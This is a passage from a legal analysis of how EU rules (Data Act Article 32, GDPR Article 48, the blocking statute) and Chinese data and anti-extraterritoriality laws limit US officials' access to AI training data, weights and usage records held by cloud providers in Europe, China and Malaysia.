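Under paragraph 2, a foreign court judgment or agency decision ordering a provider to hand over such data has legal force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. The mutual legal assistance agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since 2010, is for criminal investigations, so officials could not use it for a routine safety inspection. A Swedish court would therefore refuse to enforce a US inspection order against Microsoft's data centre. But this gives the customer only limited protection, because an American court can put pressure on Microsoft's parent company without Sweden's help.

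Paragraph 3 deals with that pressure. It applies when a provider receives a foreign order that no treaty supports and that it could not obey without risking a conflict with European law. The provider may then hand over the data only if three conditions hold:

1. The foreign legal system requires such orders to give reasons, to explain why they are proportionate and to be specific, for instance by showing a link to particular suspects or offences.
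2. A court in that country can review the provider's reasoned objection.
3. That court has the power to take due account of the interests that European law protects.

The third condition concerns the interests of "the provider of the data". The Act does not define this phrase, but it presumably means the customer who supplied the data, not the cloud company.

The cloud provider itself must judge whether the conditions hold. It may ask for the opinion of the national authority responsible for international legal cooperation, particularly if the order concerns trade secrets, and it must ask if it thinks the order could affect national security or defence. It may refuse the order if the authority finds that the conditions do not hold, or if a month passes without an answer. An American judge could set a shorter deadline, and the provider would then risk a contempt fine while it waited.

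No European authority appears to have ruled on whether American orders meet these conditions. The table gives a reasonable reading.

| US demand | Reasons, proportionality, specificity | Court review | Power to weigh European interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Mostly, though the judge looks for probable cause, not proportionality | Yes | Yes, through comity |
| Grand jury subpoena | Doubtful, since it need not give reasons | Yes | Yes, through comity |
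| Section 702 directive | Probably not | Yes, in a secret court | Doubtful |
| Order under a new inspection statute | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Yes, unless Congress excludes it |

The third condition requires only that the foreign court have the power to weigh European interests. The judge in the Chinese banks case had that power and still ordered the banks to produce their records, so a similar order for European data could meet the condition even though the provider lost. If Congress removed that power by requiring disclosure "notwithstanding any foreign law", a provider could no longer meet the European conditions for obeying. Microsoft could more easily comply lawfully in Sweden if the statute left judges some discretion.

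Under paragraph 4, a provider that is allowed to disclose data must give only the minimum permissible under a reasonable interpretation of the request. If US officials asked for records showing whether a run had exceeded 10²⁶ operations, Microsoft could send the number of chips used and the hours they ran, and withhold the logs.

Paragraph 5 requires the provider to tell the customer about a foreign authority's request before complying. The provider may delay this notice only if the request serves law enforcement, and only for as long as secrecy is needed to keep the investigation effective. The paragraph has no similar exception for national security, so a provider under a secret section 702 directive might have to choose between following American secrecy rules and following the Data Act. A safety inspection of a developer who is not suspected of an offence does not seem to count as law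 enforcement either, so the provider would have to tell the developer.

### Which parts of a training run it protects

Suppose a French developer rents 20,000 H100s from Microsoft in Sweden. Article 32 clearly binds Microsoft, because the Act applies to providers with customers in the EU wherever the provider is established. It is less clear whether Article 32 protects a Saudi developer renting the same machines. It probably does, because the chapter containing it covers "any non-personal data held in the Union" by cloud providers and doesn't mention the customer's nationality.

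The service must be a "data processing service", which the Act defines as on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that customers can obtain quickly and with little help. Ordinary cloud rental fits this definition. A cluster that Microsoft spends a year building for one developer fits it less well. Even so, lawmakers exempted custom-built services from some of the Act's rules on switching providers but not from Article 32, which suggests they regarded such services as covered.

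The weights are almost certainly "data", which the Act defines as any digital representation of acts, facts or information. The trade-secret argument is also stronger for them than for any other part of the workload. It is less clear whether they are non-personal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract information about real people from it. If a model can reproduce a private person's telephone number, the GDPR may apply to the weights in place of Article 32.

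Code is easier to classify, since it rarely contains personal data and is often a trade secret and protected by copyright. Training logs usually mix personal and non-personal data. For example, a log may record the model's error over time, which is non-personal, along with the username of the engineer who restarted the job, which is personal. Microsoft would have to separate the two kinds of data or satisfy both the Data Act and the GDPR.

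Usage measurements are the category most open to dispute. Chip hours and power readings meet the Act's broad definition of data, and Article 32 is not limited to data that the customer supplied. By contrast, lawmakers defined "exportable data" in the rules on switching as data generated by the customer's use of the service, with exceptions for trade secrets. Other parts of the Act support a narrower reading of Article 32. The notice duty in paragraph 5 concerns requests for the customer's own data, and the European Parliament and Council said these safeguards were meant to help citizens, public bodies and businesses keep control of "their data". Microsoft could argue that its invoices and meter readings belong to Microsoft.

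The answer may not matter much, because Article 32 restricts the provider only if disclosure would also conflict with another European rule. A developer could claim that the size of its cluster was a trade secret because it would reveal to competitors how much the developer was spending on its next model. That claim would be weak if the developer had announced the cluster in a press release. If no other rule protects the measurements, Microsoft can report them without breaching paragraph 1 or having to meet the conditions in paragraph 3.

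Article 32 of the Data Act protects only data held in the EU. It does not cover a backup of the weights that a developer keeps in Virginia, or the security logs that Microsoft consolidates in the United States. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary also includes Switzerland, which is outside the EU, so a developer that wants the protection of both the Data Act and Microsoft's promise has to check which country its data is in.

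Article 32 binds providers but not their customers, so it doesn't prevent a developer from disclosing its own secrets, including its model weights. The Act also doesn't affect voluntary data-sharing arrangements between companies and public bodies. An American company training in Sweden could therefore obey an inspection statute addressed to developers without meeting the conditions in paragraph 3, although the GDPR would still apply to any personal data it sent.

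A company such as Google is both a developer and a cloud provider. Article 32 of the Data Act covers data held by providers, which could literally include the weights of a model that Google trained for itself in Finland. But Google would not breach anyone's confidence by disclosing its own trade secret, so the disclosure would usually not create a conflict for Article 32 to prevent.

### Whether a reporting statute counts as a decision

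The conditions in paragraph 3 apply to judgments of foreign courts and decisions of foreign administrative authorities. A US statute requiring American providers to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations would be neither, because providers would have to report without any official ordering them to disclose a particular run.

The wording favours treating such a statute separately from judgments and decisions. The preamble mentions foreign "laws, regulations and other legal acts" that aim to give governments access to data in the EU, and covers judgments and decisions in the next sentence. The European Parliament and Council evidently distinguished between the two, but they included only judgments and decisions in paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 3 also refers to the "addressee" of a decision and requires the decision to be specific, which makes little sense for a law that applies to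 a whole industry.

On this reading, only the general duty in paragraph 1 would apply to a standing reporting requirement. Microsoft would have to take adequate measures to prevent any report that conflicted with European law, and it could not rely on the conditions in paragraph 3 to justify sending one. It would then be harder to lawfully report trade secrets under a statute than to disclose them under a court order. Microsoft could still send a report that contained only chip hours, if no other European rule protected them.

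The opposing reading relies on the law's purpose. The preamble also refers to a request "arising from a third country law", and a duty to report takes data out of the EU just as an individual order does. If paragraph 3 did not cover statutes, a foreign government could avoid its safeguards by passing a general law instead of issuing individual orders. A European court might therefore treat the statutory duty as a decision, but a duty covering every large run would probably fail the requirement of specificity. Under either reading, a provider would find it difficult to report trade secrets routinely.

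The issue would be simpler if the provider refused to report and a US agency then ordered it to disclose a named training run. That order would be a decision, and the provider could check whether it met the conditions in paragraph 3. Congress could make this the normal procedure by requiring a minimal report from providers and a separate, reasoned order for anything more.

Export licences are harder to classify under Article 32. If BIS granted a European data centre operator a licence for chips on condition that it reported on its customers, the licence would be an administrative decision addressed to that operator. But the operator would have applied for the licence and could do without the chips, so the condition may not "require" disclosure in the sense of Article 32. Even then, it would be hard for the operator to argue that it had taken adequate measures under paragraph 1, because it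 would have agreed to the condition knowing that European law might prevent it from complying.

### What providers must publish, and who enforces it

Article 28 of the Data Act requires a cloud provider to state on its website which jurisdiction the infrastructure for each service is subject to, and to describe in general terms how it prevents access by foreign governments that would conflict with EU or member state law. Its contracts must list the web pages containing this information. A developer can use it to compare providers before renting, but it may be of limited use because the jurisdiction disclosure covers the infrastructure. Microsoft could correctly list "Sweden" for its Swedish data centre without mentioning its American parent.

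Each member state appoints authorities to enforce the Act. A company established in several member states is supervised by the state where it has its main establishment, meaning the head office or registered office from which it runs its finances and operations. This is probably Ireland for Microsoft and Luxembourg for AWS's ordinary European regions, wherever the machines are. The French developer could complain to an authority in France about a disclosure by Microsoft from Sweden, but the Irish authority would probably decide the case.

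That makes Irish law unusually important. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reported in April that the Irish government had published the outline of its implementing bill on 4 February and that the bill still had to go through parliament. In Belgium, ministers had approved a draft law at the end of March. The Data Act already applied in both countries, but each needed national legislation to designate enforcers and set penalties.

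Germany was further ahead, as the Bundestag had passed its implementing law on 26 March 2026. The law gives the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy, a central role in supervision. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Bundestag removed several breaches, mainly failures to provide information or notify somebody, from the list of offences that can lead to an administrative fine, but kept the sanctions for more substantive breaches. A provider that failed to keep the information required by Article 28 on its website might therefore benefit, but letting a foreign government copy a customer's weights would be a much more substantive breach.

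The Data Act sets no maximum fine for breaking Article 32. Member states must make their penalties "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and consider, among other things, the gravity of the breach and the company's annual turnover in the EU. The Act allows data-protection authorities to impose fines on the GDPR's scale for breaches of three of its chapters, but not for breaches of the chapter on foreign governments. The provision that lets authorities demand information covers users, data holders and data recipients but does not mention cloud providers. The authorities can still investigate a provider, but they may have to rely on powers in national law.

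Weak European penalties would also matter in US courts. A judge weighing the hardship of complying with a US demand would consider what penalty a provider such as Microsoft would actually face in Ireland, and a provider that could not cite a single fine under Article 32 would have trouble showing that the penalty would be serious.

### Personal data and GDPR Article 48

The penalties for personal data are much clearer. A company that unlawfully transfers personal data out of the EU can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €250 billion, the maximum would be €10 billion. By comparison, the Chinese banks' contempt fine of $50,000 a day would total about $18 million a year. A provider forced to break one country's law might therefore be much more willing to resist an order for training data about people than an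 order for weights.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, which closely resembles Article 32(2) of the Data Act, a foreign judgment or administrative decision requiring a company to disclose personal data has force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement. But Article 48 leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for transfer, so disclosure without such an agreement can still be lawful.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* in June 2025. Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* explains that, in the board's view, a company needs both a legal basis for handling the data and a ground for sending it abroad, and a foreign authority's request is not in itself either one. An international agreement can provide both, but the board accepts that a company may sometimes find them elsewhere in the GDPR.

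Under the GDPR, a provider would find it difficult to justify giving personal data to US safety inspectors. A legal obligation can justify handling personal data only if it arises under EU or member state law. The provider might instead claim a legitimate interest in avoiding US penalties, but it would have to weigh that interest against the rights of the people whose data is involved. It would also need a legal ground for transferring the data to the US. One exception allows transfers for important reasons of public interest, but EU or member state law must recognise that interest. US officials could point out that the EU also regulates dangerous AI models and has powers to inspect them. But the exception is meant for particular situations, so it would be a poor basis for reporting on every large training run.

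A cloud provider faces another obstacle because it normally handles training data as a processor, meaning it acts on its customer's instructions. The GDPR lets a processor depart from those instructions only if EU or member state law requires it. According to the final guidelines, a European subsidiary's obligations still apply when its foreign parent company receives an order and asks it for the data.

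Inspectors who asked for a complete training set would almost certainly receive personal data. At four bytes per token, the 17 trillion tokens in the earlier example are roughly 68 terabytes of text. Much of it probably comes from websites that contain names, photo captions and forum posts, and neither Microsoft nor the developer could reliably remove every reference to a real person. Asking for a list of sources, or for the results of a search that the developer ran inside the EU, would raise fewer difficulties.

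Account records contain less personal data, but they do include the name and login address of the employee who manages the French company's account. A US reporting rule that covered only the company's name, chip type and hours would largely avoid the GDPR, because a company's name is not personal data. The abandoned proposal of January 2024 would also have required email addresses and telephone numbers, which often identify individuals.

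### Why the EU blocking statute does not apply

The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids companies to obey the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It does not currently cover an inspection order, because the annex does not list the CLOUD Act or section 702, and Congress has not yet passed an inspection statute that could be listed.

The blocking statute goes much further than Article 32 for the foreign laws it lists. European companies may not comply with those laws, even voluntarily, unless the Commission authorises it because refusal would seriously damage their interests or the EU's. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and companies can sue to recover their losses. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that the ban applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. A standing duty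 to report would therefore fall under the ban if the statute imposing it were listed.

The Commission can add a law to the annex without new legislation, although the Parliament and the member states can object. It did this in 2018, after the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran. If Congress ordered routine inspections of European training runs, the Commission could add that law too. The ban would bind Microsoft's Irish and Swedish subsidiaries, which are incorporated in the EU, but not their American parent. Microsoft would then have to stop its subsidiaries from supplying the data or let them break European law.

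Listing a statute would be a drastic response to a safety measure, and it would not guarantee that companies defy the statute. Many European companies left Iran in 2018 because they feared losing access to the American market. Listing would still give a provider a much more definite prohibition to show an American judge than Article 32 does.

### Changes under negotiation in Brussels

The EU is revising the Data Act and the GDPR together. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025, would repeal several smaller laws and concentrate the rules on data in these two regulations. One of the smaller laws is the Data Governance Act, which has its own requirements for foreign governments' requests for non-personal data (European Commission, 2025). The Data Act would then become the main EU law on such requests.

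Much of the negotiation about the Data Act has concerned trade secrets. Manufacturers of connected products must share data with the people who use them. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a proposed change that would let a manufacturer refuse if there were a high risk that companies from countries with weak protection, or companies under their control, would obtain its secrets unlawfully. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) also covers countries whose laws look strong but which fail to enforce them. This change might help a developer argue that European law regards disclosure abroad as a real danger to trade secrets, but it would not decide whether a cloud provider may obey a US inspection order.

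The conditions for foreign governments' requests have received less attention. The Data Act already provides for guidelines on whether an order meets the conditions in paragraph 3. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026) collects member states' comments from June, nine months after the Act began to apply. In it, Czechia proposes that the Commission prepare such guidelines and calls them essential for enforcing the Act.

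The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. A narrower definition would move some logs and weights from the GDPR to the Data Act, whose penalties are less certain. In the European Parliament, a joint committee draft from June included additional provisions on oversight of the Data Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a final text, which national leaders had asked for by the end of 2026.

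The June mandate would also confirm, at the request of several member states, that the GDPR's public-interest exception can cover personal data exchanged regularly under tax cooperation agreements. The EU could make transfers for AI inspections easier in a similar way if it first reached an agreement with the United States.

The Cloud and AI Development Act is a separate proposal to increase computing capacity in the EU and reduce reliance on non-EU cloud and AI services. The Commission presented it on 3 June 2026, according to EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. It was still a proposal when the service updated the briefing on 18 November. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on similar efforts by lawmakers.

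The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four assurance levels for cloud sovereignty and use them in public procurement. This would influence which clouds ministries buy, but private developers could still rent from Microsoft. The effect may be small even for public buyers. Warso and Irion (2026) conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build European alternatives, partly because it treats dependence on foreign providers as a matter of information security. For training runs, the plans for more computing capacity could matter more than the assurance levels, since European clouds now have few chips to offer.

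### Industry's objections to Article 32

Cloud companies and their trade associations have criticised these restrictions since the Commission proposed the Data Act in 2022. They complain, among other things, that the law makes a private company judge whether a foreign legal system is good enough. A provider would have to compare an American order with EU law and the law of the relevant member state, perhaps within days, and could face penalties in the US or the EU if it judged wrongly. It can consult a national authority, which reduces this burden, and can refuse the order if the authority does not reply. But neither the consultation nor the right to refuse would protect it from an American judge, and the missing guidelines strengthen the complaint.

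Companies also feared that the restrictions would make them keep ordinary industrial data in Europe, like medical records. The final text does not require this. Article 32 covers access by governments, so a company can still send its own non-personal data to an office in Texas. A cautious provider might still store everything in Europe as the simplest way to show that it had taken adequate measures. That would raise its costs, and an American court could still order it to hand over the data.

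American companies are also sensitive to rules that seem to single them out. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies, attacked the Cloud and AI Development Act on these grounds in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), released the day the Commission published the proposal. The charge is weaker against Article 32 of the Data Act, which applies to every provider serving customers in the EU and to orders from every foreign government. Alibaba would have to meet the same conditions before obeying an order from Beijing for data in its German data centres. American providers are more exposed mainly because they hold most of the data and because US law reaches so far abroad.

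A more serious objection for AI safety is that Article 32 could delay the inspection of a dangerous model. If US officials had good evidence that a training run in Sweden was producing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, waiting a month for a legal opinion could be too long. But Article 32 does not require the provider to wait. A specific, reasoned order that a court could review might meet the conditions at once, and Swedish authorities could also act under their own national-security powers, which the Data Act does not affect. The delay would be much harder to avoid if US officials demanded the weights of every large run without giving reasons.

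## How Chinese law limits foreign access

Since September 2021, Article 36 of the Data Security Law has required companies in mainland China to get government approval before giving any data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body. A decree of April 2026 also lets the government forbid all cooperation with a particular foreign investigation. Chinese firms run American cloud companies' data centres in mainland China, so a US order to Microsoft or Amazon would probably obtain little data from those centres. Article 36 does not cover data stored abroad, so a Chinese developer that trains its model in Malaysia has much weaker protection.

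### What Article 36 covers

In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), the law defines data as any record of information. The ban therefore covers account records and usage measurements as well as workload content. A provider in Beijing needs official approval to send an invoice, just as it does to send model weights, no matter how harmless the data or how fair the foreign procedure. A provider in Sweden, by contrast, may disclose non-personal data unless another European rule protects it, and may sometimes obey a US order without asking any authority.

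Lawmakers widened the ban as they drafted it. Zhou, Li and Chen (2021) compared the drafts in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* The first draft covered only foreign law-enforcement bodies, and the second added courts. Both applied only if the foreign body had asked for the data. The final text dropped that condition, so the ban also covers a company that volunteers information. Zhou and colleagues point out that, read literally, it even covers financial filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A Chinese developer would therefore take a legal risk if it sent the US government safety tests from a server in Shanghai without approval, even if it did so voluntarily to reassure officials about a new model.

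The rule still applies if the data goes through a foreign parent company first. Suppose an American company's Chinese subsidiary copies files to head office for an internal review, and head office later decides to share them with US officials. Zhou and colleagues think the sharing would still require approval, and that the subsidiary would probably be liable if it knew of the disclosure and helped. They consider its liability uncertain if head office took the data from China entirely on its own.

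Article 48 sets the penalties:

| Breach of Article 36 | Fine for the organisation | Fine for the people responsible | Effect on the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100,000 to 1 million yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Order to correct the breach |
| With serious consequences | 1 million to 5 million yuan | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | Possible suspension or loss of licence |

Five million yuan is about $700,000. The contempt fine of $50,000 a day that the Chinese banks faced in Washington would exceed that in about two weeks, so a large company that compared only the fines might choose to break Chinese law. But losing its licence would cost it much more, and the managers who approved the disclosure would have to pay their own fines.

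### Whether a US regulator is "law enforcement"

The Data Security Law does not define "law-enforcement institution". The term clearly covers US prosecutors, and probably the BIS agents who investigate export violations. Whether it covers BIS officials who review licence applications, or a safety regulator who checks every large training run without suspecting anyone of an offence, is less clear. Zhou and colleagues think the literal wording could cover any part of the US executive branch. The Chinese term, *zhifa*, supports this reading because it commonly includes the work of administrative regulators such as market inspectors. A company that relied on a narrower meaning would take a considerable risk.

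At least one Chinese company has already interpreted Article 36 of the Data Security Law broadly. In April 2024 the European Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to find out whether it had received unfair subsidies. The Commission asked for employees' emails on servers in China. Nuctech refused and cited the Data Security Law, according to China Daily (2026), although the Commission was enforcing subsidy rules, not criminal law. The Chinese government relied on a different regulation when it defended Nuctech two years later, so the case did not settle what Article 36 means.

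Whether BIS counts as law enforcement affects the lists of remote users that some Chinese chip buyers must supply under its January 2026 rule. These buyers give their lists to the exporter, a private company, but know that BIS will receive them. If BIS does count as law enforcement, the buyers would be unwise to supply the lists without Chinese approval. The same question would arise if a private verifier of the kind proposed in the FRONTIER Act forwarded a developer's records to the Commerce Department.

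### How a company asks for approval

China has a clear procedure only for criminal cases. Under Article 4 of its 2018 law on international criminal judicial assistance, nobody in China may give evidence or other help to a foreign criminal proceeding without official consent. The law named several authorities but did not say which should give this consent. Rules issued in April 2024 made a review office at the Ministry of Justice responsible for it.

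CTILS's *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (2025), written by lawyers at the Chinese firm Jingtian & Gongcheng, explains how the office works. If a foreign prosecutor writes directly to a company in China, the company must report this within 30 days. The office then decides whether to require a formal government-to-government request. If the foreign authority does not submit one, or China rejects it, the company may not supply the evidence.

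A company that wants to volunteer evidence applies to the same office. It must describe the case and the evidence, explain how the recipient will use and protect the evidence, and attach its industry regulator's opinion if it has one. The office should decide within 60 days but can take longer for complex cases. Liao, a lawyer at the Chinese firm Han Kun, notes that the rules contain no specific standards for these decisions and no procedure for challenging a refusal.

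Practice in civil cases has changed repeatedly and is now much more relaxed than the wording of Article 36 suggests. Before 2023 a company applied to a Ministry of Justice centre, which reviewed the documents with the Supreme People's Court and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By mid-2025 the centre had stopped taking such applications. It told the Jingtian & Gongcheng lawyers that evidence containing no state secrets should go through the ordinary procedures for exporting data, under which small amounts may need no approval.

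A routine AI safety inspection is an administrative matter, so it fits neither procedure. The lawyers' guide notes that foreign requests may arise from administrative investigations but gives no separate procedure for them. A developer willing to cooperate with US inspectors might therefore not know which office to ask. The ministry could still take up the case, and would presumably consult the departments responsible for AI and national security.

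Formal requests between governments are slow. Practitioners cited by Liao said that before the 2024 rules, cases usually took six months to a year and sometimes several years. The 20,000-chip run calculated earlier lasted 150 days, so the developer could have finished it and released the model before an answer came. The new rules set a limit of 30 days for urgent requests and 45 or 90 days for ordinary ones, but no limit for "major and complicated" matters. China would probably put a demand for the weights of a leading model in that last category.

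### Personal information and important data

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law repeats the ban for personal information stored in China, but with much higher fines. Reed Smith's *Chinese data security laws increasingly create roadblocks for litigants* puts them at up to about $7.8 million or 5% of a company's annual revenue. A developer could therefore face a larger fine for handing over a training set full of names than for handing over the finished weights.

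American judges have not always accepted this law as an obstacle. In one case described by the Jingtian & Gongcheng lawyers, a company argued that it needed separate consent from each person named in its documents. The court replied that the law exempts "statutory duties or obligations", which could include duties under American law. Chinese lawyers have criticised the ruling. The ruling concerned individual consent, so it does not remove the need for government approval under Article 41.

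A separate set of rules protects "important data", whose loss or misuse could harm national security, the economy or the public interest. A company must pass a CAC security assessment before it sends such data to anyone abroad, including its parent company. Each industry's regulator is responsible for defining which data is important, and Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025) reported that regulators were still drafting their standards. A company does not need to apply for an assessment until the authorities tell it that its data is important or a public catalogue lists the data, according to DLA Piper's *China CAC publishes official Q&As for cross-border data transfer regulation* (2025). The government can therefore quickly stop a developer from transferring model weights by notifying it that they are important data. Data that bears on national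 security can also count as "core" data, and violations involving core data can lead to prosecution and fines of up to 10 million yuan.

No Chinese authority appears to have published how often it approves disclosures under Article 36. The nearest figure is DLA Piper's report that 63.9% of the data fields in the CAC's assessments of important data passed. Applications for those assessments mostly concern ordinary business, such as a carmaker sending test results to its headquarters. Approval for a foreign government to inspect an AI model is probably much rarer.

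### Orders that forbid cooperation

China has also adopted rules against foreign sanctions and export controls. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) traces them from a list of "unreliable entities" in 2020, through the Commerce Ministry's blocking rules and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in 2021, to implementing regulations in 2025 and two State Council decrees in 2026. Decree 835, of April 2026, matters most for inspections because it concerns "improper" attempts by foreign states to apply their laws outside their territory.

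Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* includes a full translation of the rules. The Ministry of Justice and other departments first consider whether the foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a reasonable connection with the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies. If they find it improper, the ministry can announce this publicly, after which no organisation or individual may carry out the measure or help others to do so.

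Officials can inspect the premises of anyone they suspect of helping and copy documents there. Those who disobey a prohibition order risk fines and restrictions on trade, data transfers and travel. The government can also put a foreign company that promotes or takes part in the measure on a public list, freeze its assets in China and forbid Chinese companies to deal with it. Chinese citizens and companies that suffer losses can sue whoever carried out the measure. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption under the decree, so Microsoft's Chinese partner could apply, but there is no obvious way for Microsoft itself to do so.

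The ministry first used the decree on 15 May 2026, when it announced that the Commission's investigation of Nuctech was improper because it demanded broad and unnecessary information located in China. A second announcement in August protected the online retailer JD.com, whose $2.5 billion bid for the German electronics chain Ceconomy the Commission was investigating under the same subsidy rules, according to China Economic Review's *China orders entities not to assist EU’s JD.com probe* (2026). The Commerce Ministry has separately issued its first blocking order against US sanctions, as Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains.

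A public order from Beijing gives a company better evidence of a legal conflict, because the company can at least show that the prohibition is real and specific. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* points out that Chinese companies previously had to persuade foreign courts using their own reading of Chinese law, and often failed. The EU's courts had told Nuctech that it must supply emails that computers in its European offices could open. In the United States, Reed Smith reports, a federal judge in New Jersey rejected a Chinese company's year-long attempt to withhold documents under the state-secrets, data-security and personal-information laws.

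A company that refuses access because China forbids it might still lose. Mei (2026), in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, expects the Commission to disregard the Nuctech announcement, since EU law does not excuse a company because a foreign government has forbidden it to comply. American courts do weigh such prohibitions, but the Chinese banks lost despite letters from China's justice ministry. A company caught between the two governments would then have to choose which one's penalties to face.

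A US law that demanded data from training runs in China would give the ministry a stronger reason to act than the subsidy cases did. Model weights are worth far more than a few managers' emails, and Beijing would regard them as a matter of national security. China has already called the November 2026 chip rule "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But a US government advisory to American companies on 30 November listed only the two EU cases as uses of Decree 835, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026).

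The same advisory warned about Decree 834, on supply chain security. American officials say China could use it to punish companies for due diligence and audits, according to *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026). BIS now expects data centre operators to find out who owns their customers. An operator with business in China may hesitate to ask about a customer's parent company, even though a few such questions involve much less than an audit of Chinese suppliers.

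### Who runs American clouds in China

Even without these laws, US officials would have trouble obtaining records from an American-branded cloud in mainland China. Cloud companies there need a telecommunications licence, and Beijing largely forbids foreign ownership in that sector (Caixin Global, *Microsoft, 21Vianet Extend China Cloud Partnership*, 2018). Microsoft and Amazon therefore supply the technology to Chinese companies, which hold the licences and run the service.

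Microsoft's partner is 21Vianet, which launched Azure in China in 2014. 21Vianet's subsidiary Shanghai Blue Cloud operates and sells the service. Microsoft describes Azure in China as physically separate from its other clouds, and customers sign their contracts with 21Vianet. Amazon's partners are Sinnet, which operates the AWS region in Beijing, and Ningxia Western Cloud Data (NWCD), which operates the one in Ningxia, in the north-west. In 2017 Amazon sold Sinnet the Beijing region's physical equipment for up to 2 billion yuan, then about $300 million. Customers need a separate AWS account to use these two regions.

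21Vianet, Sinnet and NWCD therefore hold the account records and usage measurements that Microsoft and Amazon hold themselves in Sweden or Germany, and they have physical access to the machines. Microsoft's *Intune operated by 21Vianet in China* says that customers control access to their own data, and customers can encrypt their files as they would elsewhere. But the arrangement protects customers much better from the US government than from the Chinese government, because Article 35 of the Data Security Law obliges companies to cooperate when Chinese police or security agencies need data for an investigation or for national security.

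An American court would find it hard to say that Microsoft controls this data, because 21Vianet is not its subsidiary. 21Vianet could refuse a request from Microsoft for a customer's files, and Article 36 would require it to refuse unless it had approval. The government would have a better argument in a court that treats the practical ability to obtain records as control. Microsoft writes the software, and its engineers may sometimes have to help repair a serious fault. If they could reach a customer's machine without 21Vianet's help, a judge might find that Microsoft had control.

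US officials could also pursue the Chinese operator directly. 21Vianet's parent company listed on Nasdaq in 2011, so American securities regulators have some power over it. But a court would need a connection between that listing and a training run in Shanghai, and after the Supreme Court's *Daimler* ruling it could not assume one. US officials would have even weaker grounds for pursuing Sinnet or NWCD.

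The structure resembles Microsoft's German trustee cloud, which failed commercially. Foreign cloud companies have no alternative in China, and the partnership with 21Vianet is now in its thirteenth year. This arrangement probably protects a customer from US orders better than any American-owned European service does.

Chinese developers mostly train frontier models on their own machines or on machines rented from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, so an inspection mandate addressed to American cloud companies would not cover those runs. This makes China's legal limits on foreign access less important for frontier training. US officials have more influence over Chinese developers that rent advanced chips abroad.

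### A Chinese developer's run in Malaysia

Article 36 forbids organisations in China to hand over data stored on the mainland. If a Beijing company rents 20,000 chips from a data centre in Malaysia and stores its code, training data and weights there, neither the data nor the data centre's operator is in China. Zhou and colleagues conclude that Article 36 generally does not apply even to data that originated in China, if a company collected and stored it directly abroad. Early drafts did not say where the organisation had to be, but the final text limits the ban to organisations in China, perhaps because China would struggle to punish anyone else.

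Developers rarely keep everything in one place, which narrows the gap. If engineers in Beijing download the logs every night or keep a backup of the weights, Article 36 protects those copies. It does not protect the originals in Malaysia, which the operator could show to US inspectors if Malaysian law and its contract allowed. The developer may also need a CAC assessment before it sends training data to Malaysia, if the data includes important data or a large amount of personal information. That assessment governs the export from China and does not in itself stop the Malaysian operator from cooperating with the US government.

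The 2018 law on criminal assistance could still restrict the developer's own staff, because it applies to people and organisations in China wherever the evidence is. An engineer in Beijing would need approval to send the Malaysian logs to an American prosecutor through a remote login. The law would not cover a safety inspection unconnected to a criminal case.

Article 2 of the Data Security Law reaches further, providing for legal liability when somebody handles data outside China in a way that harms China's national security, the public interest, or the rights of Chinese citizens or organisations. A Malaysian company that gave away a Chinese developer's weights could fall within that description. But the article leaves the penalties to other laws, so it gives little idea of what would happen to the company.

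Decree 835 is the more serious threat because it applies according to what the foreign measure is, not where the data is. The Ministry of Justice could declare a US inspection order improper and forbid everyone, including the Malaysian operator, to help. Both of the ministry's announcements so far concerned information in China, so a case about machines in Malaysia would extend the decree's use beyond them. If the developer had no American customers, the order would have a weak connection with the United States. The ministry could emphasize that, though Washington would answer that the chips are American.

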